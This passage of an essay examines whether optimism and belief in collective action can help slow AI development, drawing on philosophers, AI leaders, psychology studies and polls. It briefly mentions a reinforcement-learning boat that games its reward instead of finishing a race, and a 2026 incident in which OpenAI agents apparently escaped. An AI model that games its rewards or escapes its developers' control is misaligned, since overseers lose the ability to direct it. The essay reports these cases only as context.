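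One of Plan A's co-authors guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown and 95% if people carry out the plan well for ten years. To apply the formula, suppose someone accepts both figures but sees only a 5% chance that people will do this, and otherwise expects no slowdown. She would then put the chance of a great future at about 24%, even though she thinks the plan would almost guarantee one if carried out well.

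The formula can mislead in two ways. First, it misleads if the two probabilities on the right don't describe what acting would change. Governments might agree to a pause only after a terrible accident, when the danger was already high. Worlds with a pause could then be worse on average than worlds without one, even if the pause helped, just as people who have heart surgery die sooner than people who never needed it.

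The other is that *a* depends partly on what people believe about it, unlike the chance of rain. In the stag hunt, a country does best to hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will, so two governments that expect the worst of each other can bring it about.

### Danaher's modest optimism

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher starts with optimism as a forecast. He defines it as the stance that the good does or will prevail over the bad, where a stance is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person keeps up over time. A techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in this. Neither definition requires faith in people, and some techno-optimists think humans are badly flawed and expect technology to save people from themselves.

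Danaher says a techno-optimist has to defend four premises, which concern the facts, the values used to judge them, the claim that the good prevails by those values, and the role of technology. Separating these premises helps to locate some of the disagreements about AI. Bostrom and Häggström, for example, disagree less about what superintelligence could do than about whose interests count, which is a question of values.

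Optimism also comes in different strengths. In the strongest form, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology alone is enough to achieve this. In the weakest, the good might narrowly prevail, and technology would help. Danaher considers the strong form indefensible because nobody can predict technology far ahead and people can use it to do terrible harm. Societies also need ways to choose among new ideas. Markets select the profitable ones, democracies the popular ones, and scientists the ones that survive testing, but Danaher points out that none of these specifically selects the ideas that will make the good prevail.

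He defends a modest version, which makes four claims:

1. It is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail.
2. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together.
3. If people believe they can bring this about, they are more likely to act in ways that do.
4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

The first claim is very weak, since technology might equally help the bad to prevail. The second matters most for AI because it implies that acting helps, though it doesn't specify how much. A person could accept it and still give a forecast as gloomy as 0.23. Danaher would consider that person a weak optimist at most, while Romer could call them a conditional optimist.

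### Four people who say the future is a choice

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, comes close to the first row of the table. In *AI is not inevitable*, he announces a nonprofit called Evitable, which he describes as a bet that "society will reject AI". He writes that humanity seems to be on course to build a technology with a good chance of killing everyone, and that he plans to "go down fighting" however bad the odds. But he thinks governments could prevent this by getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them, because AI depends on a concentrated supply chain, enormous investments and government support. He calls the remaining barriers "political, not technical".

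That is mostly right for his own plan, because a shutdown is easier to verify than a slowdown. Hidden chips would still be a technical problem. The political barriers are very large, as MIRI's researchers conceded when they drafted their treaty. Krueger admits that success is not guaranteed. He hopes to improve the odds by showing people how dangerous the situation is and that they still have the power to stop it.

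Plenty of just causes have lost, which weakens his argument that his cause is just and the truth is on his side, "and that means we can win". His comparison of superintelligence with nuclear weapons is a better argument. Governments have slowed the spread of weapons that already exist, and he thinks it should be easier to find the will to stop one that doesn't. He doubts that the United States would have let North Korea build the world's first nuclear bomb.

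Amodei has worked on AI since 2014. By his own account, he had rejected the idea that building it means rolling "grim cosmic dice" before Anthropic existed. He thinks the risk depends on factors such as how well developers can look inside a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore asked how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and he still believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

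Amodei has also put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, which may sound like dice again. But a forecast can be an average over good and bad choices. If the risk were 1% with the right choices and 40% with the wrong ones, an overall risk of 15% would imply a 64% chance of the right choices. (These figures are only an illustration.)

He is less hopeful about a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". In the formula, "infeasible" means that *a* is close to zero, and "undesirable" means that acting would add nothing or do harm. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a pause were desirable but infeasible, people would have a reason to try to make it feasible, and such efforts sometimes succeed. Before September 2026, few people would have expected the heads of the four biggest labs to support a slower pace within hours of one another.

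Jack Clark, also a founder of Anthropic, uses the word in yet another way. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) called people technology optimists if they think someone can build AI with human-level abilities, perhaps soon. By that definition, MIRI's researchers are optimists too. Clark said he was also optimistic about alignment, but added that "success isn't certain" and that he was "deeply afraid".

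Clark explained his fear with an AI system that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when they worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained it to steer a boat in a racing video game by rewarding it for a high score. The boat circled, repeatedly hitting the same high-scoring target and setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark said that getting a language model to be helpful is the same kind of problem.

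Fear of what happens when people are careless is easily compatible with optimism about what people can do. Clark wanted people outside the companies to act too, and told them to "force us" to share data about jobs and to publish details about misaligned systems. He also expected a crisis that would let politicians be more ambitious. The escape of OpenAI's agents nine months later was something like that crisis, though Congress hasn't yet passed a law in response.

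Clark said he saw no technical obstacles to much more powerful AI, as long as "we give it the resources it needs". Investors and governments decide whether to provide those resources, so even this very confident forecast depends on their choice.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book about neural networks, came to optimism after years of doubting whether he should work on technology at all. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking the book offline. He fears that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether someone who believes this can still be an optimist. He thinks so, if they study the danger and then work to overcome it. He compares people who deny the danger to a cancer patient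 who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong.

Nielsen's explanation has a lot in common with Romer's. Life has become much safer over the past few centuries, even as technology has given individuals more power to do harm. Nielsen thinks people made life safer by building institutions and learning to cooperate, whereas a complacent optimist would just assume the trend will continue. In his view, safety seems to come without effort for the same reason that progress does. He wants to speed up work on safety together with work on technology, which he calls "coceleration". This includes safety work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

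This is not an argument for a pause. Nielsen describes people who want to stop AI as pessimistic about every other solution. They could reply that if safety is behind, slowing everything else is one way to let it catch up.

Nielsen also distrusts predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. He calls prediction "the passive view of an outsider" and says that timelines are "something we are collectively deciding". He has a point, because any predicted date depends on assumptions about what governments will do. His own guess of one to three decades applies only if there is no disaster and nobody takes strong action. But people who act also need predictions. A child building a treehouse has to predict whether the branch will hold. "We" also overstates how many people are deciding, since a few companies and governments now make most of the decisions.

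### Agency through building

People who want to build AI faster also claim to believe in human agency. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) writes, "We believe in agency, in individualism," and says that people are the masters of technology and not its victims. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and we are all responsible for it.

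Krueger could have written that, but Andreessen draws the opposite conclusion. He says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also says that a campaign to demoralise society has used "existential risk" as one of its names.

Parts of the manifesto sound complacent. Andreessen describes markets and technology as a machine that spirals upward forever. But he also wants people to drive it deliberately, and he complains that excessive caution held back nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. He must therefore believe that people can stop a valuable technology. Andreessen and Krueger agree that society could hold AI back, but Krueger thinks this would make a good future more likely, and Andreessen thinks it would make one less likely.

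Reid Hoffman, the investor who defended Anthropic against David Sacks, divides people into four camps, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*. Doomers want to stop AI, gloomers think it will inevitably take jobs and displace people, and zoomers want to go at full speed. Hoffman counts himself among the bloomers, who want to move forward but slow down at times. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato argue that when millions of people gain access to a breakthrough technology at once, each benefits from the others' new abilities as well as their own. For example, someone who uses AI to write more clearly also helps their readers.

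In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to that book, Hoffman says that "if a technology can be created, humans will create it". He argues that people form competing groups, which makes a national ban difficult and a global one even harder, since it would require armed rivals to cooperate. He thinks pauses and prohibitions won't help, and that the best way to prevent a bad future is to steer towards a better one. He wants companies to release AI step by step and correct their course as they learn. He expects some readers to call this determinism, and replies that a compass still lets people choose their direction.

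So Hoffman thinks people can choose how to build AI but not whether to. The rule he bases this on is too strong, as the restraint on human cloning shows. A weaker rule, that people usually build what brings great profit or power, would fit the record better, but it would allow exceptions.

People can also correct course only after mistakes they survive, and the argument for a halt is about a mistake they might not survive. Releasing AI in steps doesn't help with systems that companies never release, such as the prototype involved in OpenAI's July incident. Hoffman is right, though, that a ban doesn't create a good future by itself, because people would still have to use the time to build one.

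Hoffman and the campaigners also mean different things by agency. He defines it as the ability to make choices and influence our own lives. A person with a good AI tutor and a good AI doctor may gain much more of this agency, yet have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence. The campaigners mostly want people to be able to make that decision together. The two kinds of agency can conflict, because a moratorium would remove some individual choices, while a race takes away everyone's choice to live without superintelligence. In *Superagency*, Hoffman asks readers to imagine an England where the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, had won and the country fell behind its neighbours. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but not against all countries stopping, since the neighbours would have stopped too.

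Hoffman discloses that he has invested in several AI companies and acknowledges that some readers will dismiss his optimism as hype. He says he invests because he believes in the technology. That may well be true, but it doesn't make his arguments better or worse.

### The idle argument

Hoffman's rule is a mild form of a belief that some people in the industry state more bluntly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who was helping to build superintelligence at one of the big AI labs. He expected people to permanently lose control of their future to an AI, which with luck would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he said superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point".

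*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for telling the public that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. These claims are convenient for anyone who would rather not be stopped, but they could still be true, so they need an answer.

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar one, which they called the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a work on fate from 44 BC, gives the example of a sick man:

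1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you see a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in seeing a doctor.

In the modern version, superintelligence takes the place of the recovery, and a campaign for a treaty takes the place of the doctor. Either someone will build superintelligence or nobody will, so the campaign is either hopeless or unnecessary.

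The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He pointed out that some events are fated together. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo the wrestler can't be fated to compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, the patient may be fated to recover because he sees the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply is exactly right, but adds that fatalism may cause other problems for people deciding what to do.

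The same reply works for AI. If nobody will ever build superintelligence, that may be because campaigners won a treaty. If somebody will build it, the campaigners will fail or never try, but it doesn't follow that they would have failed whatever they did. The idle argument assumes that the chance of a good outcome is the same whether or not people act, which is what it was meant to prove.

Two better arguments remain. The first resembles an objection by Carneades, a later philosopher who, according to Cicero, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. Carneades argued that if earlier causes fixed everything, including whether the patient sees the doctor, nothing would be in our power. He concluded that fate does not govern everything. A modern pessimist can raise a similar worry without the metaphysics, by arguing that a treaty would work but that money and rivalry will prevent governments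 from ever signing one.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't address this, because she claims only that *a* is close to zero. That is a claim about politics, which people have to judge by the evidence. A worldwide halt does seem unlikely soon, since neither Washington nor Beijing has offered one. The evidence is much less discouraging about smaller steps, such as a speed limit for American companies. And if a halt is unlikely but its failure isn't inevitable, people still have a reason to try.

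The second argument is about one person or one company. Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, each with an independent 80% chance of succeeding within ten years. What happens if some of them stop?

| Companies still trying | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Five | 99.97% |
| Four | 99.84% |
| Two | 96% |
| One | 80% |
| None | 0% |

The first company to stop makes almost no difference, but the last one to stop removes an 80% risk. Each of the five can therefore truthfully say that superintelligence would probably arrive without it, although all five together could prevent it. The same is true of an engineer who is considering resigning and knows someone else will take the job.

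This is a good reason not to expect much from one company stopping alone, but it gives a company no reason to refuse an agreement to stop only if the others do. A lab that thinks superintelligence is dangerous but says "it will happen anyway" should be keen to sign one. Anthropic made roughly this offer in June 2026, when it said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. The table assumes that one company's decision doesn't change the others', but Amodei thinks his "race to the top" influences them. When new recruits say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

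The numbers are much smaller for an ordinary citizen. The first person in the earlier table thinks that acting adds 0.3 to the chance of a good outcome. If she could raise the chance of action by one in a hundred million, she would raise the chance of a good outcome by three in a billion. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still save 24 lives on average. But nobody can measure such a small effect, and a clumsy campaigner might make action less likely. The calculation shows only that a small influence can be worth using, much like a single vote in a national election.

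### Whether this is wishful thinking

Critics often accuse optimists of wishful thinking. Danaher considers this the most serious objection to techno-optimism. He cites the philosopher Alexander Wilson, who argues that people who call for optimism about technology must secretly believe in a kind of magic, in which the future reaches back to reward them for their attitude.

Danaher answers that no magic is necessary if beliefs affect actions and actions affect the future. He adds that pessimists can't predict the future reliably either. This is a good defence of the general idea, but it doesn't show that people can do much about AI in particular.

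Conditional optimism about a pause depends on at least three factual claims: that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, that an agreement would last long enough for them to do so, and that campaigners can make such an agreement more likely. Any of these could be false. In Gan's scenario, a pause slightly raises the risk if nobody learns anything during it. If Tom Davidson is right about stockpiled chips, a pause that collapsed could do much more harm. Acting would then add a negative number in the formula, so greater belief in a pause would leave people worse off.

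Amodei's optimism is also conditional. He claims that the risks of continuing will be very small if companies and governments make the right choices. Lifland and Mowshowitz dispute this. Believing in human agency therefore doesn't settle whether to pause, since someone very confident that people can control AI has less reason to stop building it.

Romer is unusually open about the risk of being wrong. He was "willing to bet" that once the United States took the lead on climate change, nations would find it much easier to coordinate than most people think. The United States has never adopted a national carbon tax, so it has not tested his bet. An optimist about an AI treaty is making a similar bet, with less time to recover if she is wrong. She can guard against wishful thinking by saying in advance what would change her mind, such as Beijing refusing inspections after Washington had accepted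 them, or several years of extra safety research that did not make any kind of failure less common.

If Danaher's third claim is right, believing that a treaty is possible makes people more likely to work for one. That would be a good reason to spread the belief, but it wouldn't show that a treaty would work, so she can't use it to defend her bet.

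## Whether belief in collective action leads people to act

Danaher's third claim was that people are more likely to help bring about a good outcome if they believe they can. Psychologists have studied this idea for decades, though hardly ever in relation to AI. Much of the recent evidence is about climate change.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can do something or reach a goal. Collective efficacy is a group's belief that it can achieve its aim by acting together. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* lists several types of efficacy, including participatory efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution helps the group succeed. Someone can be sure that a large enough movement would stop the AI race and still see no point in joining the movement.

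### Belief and protest

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) summarized the older research in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*. They pooled 53 samples, with 12,758 people in total, to compare belief in a group's power with support for protest. Support meant approving of a protest, intending to join one, or actually signing a petition or demonstrating. The average correlation was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so differences in belief account for about 12% of the differences in support. Psychologists would call that a medium-sized link, but it ranged from roughly zero to 0.80 across samples.

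Protesting might make people confident, rather than the other way round. But the correlation was much the same, at 0.36, in the studies that allowed some conclusion about causes. This is some evidence that belief leads to protest. However, some of those studies only measured belief first and protest later, instead of running an experiment, so something else, such as having friends in the movement, could have caused both.

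The link also gets weaker as people have to do more. Van Zomeren and colleagues studied two other motives, a sense of injustice and identification with a group. Across the three motives, the correlations were at least 0.45 with approving of protest, about 0.36 with intending to take part, and between 0.21 and 0.30 with taking part.

Belief in success predicted protest no better than the other two motives did. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) summarised 403 samples with 123,707 people and added morality as a fourth motive. So people who expect to lose may still act because they are angry or think it is right. David Krueger seems to be one of them, since he plans to "go down fighting" against superintelligence whatever the odds.

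Conviction may not be enough to make people act either. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising.

### Hope that motivates and hope that doesn't

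Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether good news about climate change, such as the fact that global carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, motivates people. They had 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and were less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also didn't make people any more confident that they could make a difference.

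The optimistic message was about falling risk, though, not about what people could achieve together, so it is more relevant to Romer's complacent optimism than to his conditional optimism. Campaigners who want a slowdown might take it as a reason not to advertise every improvement in AI safety.

Other researchers tried to separate useful hope from useless hope. In 2013 they surveyed 1,310 Americans, leaving out those who were sure that global warming wasn't happening. They compared people's beliefs with their support for climate policies and their willingness to take political action if someone they respected asked them to:

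| Belief | Example | Correlation with policy support | Correlation with willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| False hope | Nature or technology will solve it | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is too late to do anything | −0.40 | −0.43 |

People who had both constructive hope and constructive doubt were more willing to act than either belief alone would predict. False hope and fatalism tended to occur in the same people, with a correlation of 0.64. This fits the earlier formula, because someone who expects a rescue and someone who expects disaster can both think that acting adds nothing.

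These are all correlations, and some are nearly true by definition. For example, a person who thinks nobody needs to worry about global warming will not want strict climate policies.

Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment on AI, which would test whether telling people that superintelligence is inevitable lowers their support for regulation. Judging by the figures for fatalism, it might, but people who dislike regulation for other reasons may also find fatalism a convenient excuse.

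*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that messages about collective efficacy can lead people to act. It tested 17 messages about climate change on 31,324 Americans and measured several kinds of advocacy, including whether people wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and promised that joining in would make people happier. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Goldwert summed it up as telling people that collective action "has worked in the past, it can work again". The message raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

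Ten points was the largest effect, and the typical effect was smaller. The message combined a claim about success with a promise of good feelings, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the belief in success contributed. An appeal to keep America's natural world pure and sacred was also among the most effective messages, and it worked even on Republicans.

Demanding behaviour is harder to change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran an experiment in 63 countries that also included a message with examples of successful collective action. None of their messages got people to do more of the most effortful task, which paid for planting trees, and several led them to do less. Planting trees isn't political action, so this doesn't contradict the American result, but it does suggest that people agree with a message more readily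 than they put effort into acting on it.

Campaigners may also fail to create the belief. In 2022 Oxfam told visitors to its homepage that a radically better world was "within our grasp". According to Anspach and Draguljić (2025), the messages advocacy groups most often use to increase people's sense of efficacy failed to do so in earlier tests. Describing a real victory may work better than a slogan.

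### Guessing what other people think

Many people will contribute to a common cause only if they think others will. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly think most others don't.

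People close to policy make the same mistake. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, questioned 191 people who attended the assembly in 2024. On average, the attendees guessed that 37% of people worldwide were willing to contribute.

In the 125-country survey, each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others would contribute was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of saying they would contribute themselves. If the guess causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people often assume that others resemble them, which would produce the same pattern even if correcting their guesses changed nothing. The guesses may also be more accurate than they look, because people could say yes to an interviewer without paying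 anything, and they may have been guessing how many others would really pay.

The climate findings probably apply to AI only in part. Small cuts in emissions add up, but a slowdown that leaves out one leading company may achieve little. Climate campaigners can also cite laws that their movement helped to pass, while AI campaigners have to cite victories from other causes.

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US cited the 1963 test ban and the later ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles at a rally outside the Capitol in April 2026. "We've done it before. We can do it again," De Simone said in the speech, published as *A future worth fighting for*. That is almost exactly the message that worked best for Goldwert and colleagues. De Simone also called inevitability "a coward's retort" and argued that the AI lobby wouldn't spend millions fighting regulation if nobody could stop superintelligence.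 This doesn't quite follow, because companies also fight rules that would merely cost them money.

### Polls on slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% gave a similar answer, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

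Fewer pollsters have asked about a ban, and the answer depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The results in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* include these three choices:

| Choice offered to voters | Chose the first | Chose the second |
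|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% | 17% |

A supporter of a halt could quote the last row, and an opponent could quote the row above it. The institute interprets the results as showing that voters want required safeguards, which seems fair. That puts the typical voter closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's, at least before the OpenAI incident in July.

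The Future of Life Institute published a survey in October 2025, the same month as its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In the survey, two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely (at least a 61% chance) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it without proper safeguards. But majorities also considered the benefits a good reason to develop such AI and the risks a good reason not to.

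People sound similarly torn when they answer open-ended questions. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken opinions from 1,087 adults. The largest group, about a third, was concerned but had mixed feelings.

Much of the concern is about work. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Someone who wants a slowdown for that reason might be satisfied with retraining or a tax on AI companies, neither of which would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

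Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most countries. In a 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. People can trust today's AI and still want limits on superintelligence, but the gap is a reason not to assume that Chinese and American citizens want the same thing.

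### From agreeing to acting

Large majorities have told pollsters since 2023 that they want AI development to slow down, but companies have so far done the opposite. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by an advocacy group that wants regulation, includes a poll from August 2023 in which 72% preferred to slow down AI development. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that development needed to slow down. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that support has fallen.

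One reason is that wanting a slowdown takes no effort and may not affect how anyone votes. Public Citizen also reports that 76% of voters would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI. But that question is only about AI, and a voter who agrees may still choose a candidate because of prices or healthcare. Another difficulty, according to Fox News, is that voters want to go slow on AI but don't know who should guide its development.

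Climate change shows how large the gap between opinion and action can be. In the 125-country survey, 89% of people wanted their government to do more. Yet *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people, which would be fewer than 800,000 worldwide, take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism.

PauseAI wants to close this gap for AI. It says Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that politicians who already accept its argument need voters who will reward them for acting on it.

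PauseAI reports that by mid-2026 it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had national groups in more than 15 countries. About 200 people applied to volunteer each month. Its London march in February, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, drew about 300 people. Supporters in 14 countries sent thousands of emails to politicians, and the German branch briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

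This is a lot of activity for the money, but most of it is effort rather than results. PauseAI also published the list in an appeal for funds, when it expected to run out of money in October. The closest thing to a result came in Britain. Sixty politicians signed the British branch's open letter to Demis Hassabis, and the press coverage revealed that Google DeepMind hadn't given the government's AI institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though DeepMind could have had other reasons. Giving early access for testing also didn't commit the company to building its next model more slowly.

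The bigger appeals have a worse record. Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement stopped any leading company. Failure can also do harm if people conclude that campaigning is useless or if, as Leicht fears, it turns politicians against milder rules. Campaigners can reply that movements often look useless until an accident makes people listen, and that people need to be organised before that happens. The July incident was a fair test of this. It led several companies to change their public positions within two months, but Congress has still not passed a law.

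### What signing a letter tells the others

A public letter can change what people do without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Before July 2026, an OpenAI researcher who wanted a slower pace might have thought that few colleagues agreed, and that researchers at Anthropic or Google would take advantage of any delay. "Pacing the Frontier" gave researchers at all these companies a list of names, so they could see how many others agreed and knew that their colleagues and rivals had seen it too. An anonymous survey inside each company would have shown how many agreed, but not which senior people were willing to be named.

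This matters in the stag hunt, where a company or country should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would keep to a shared limit, and then sees that the rival's chief scientist has signed a letter. How much should the signature change that estimate?

| | Demanding letter | Easy letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of signing if the rival would keep to a limit | 60% | 90% |
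| Chance of signing if it would not | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a rival who signed would keep to a limit | 75% | 56% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off. More people will sign an easy letter, but each signature reveals less. In this example, only the demanding letter raises the company's confidence above 60%.

"Pacing the Frontier" was fairly easy to sign, since its signers requested only the ability to slow down. Still, some signers stayed anonymous, so they evidently saw a risk in signing.

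Axios reports that the day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". He also said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The heads of the biggest labs backed a slower pace at almost the same time in September, as one would expect if each had been waiting for the others.

The letter may have made that easier, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the OpenAI incident a week earlier, which helped change Amodei's mind. OpenAI and Anthropic had also backed the letter, so the employees were not simply persuading reluctant bosses but also making public some support that already existed.

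Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have postponed or paused some of their training. A rival can learn more from these delays than from a signature, because a company that didn't intend to slow down would be less likely to delay its training than to sign a letter. There has been less progress on the letter's request for government help in building the tools to slow down together, and the United States and China have not agreed on any inspections.
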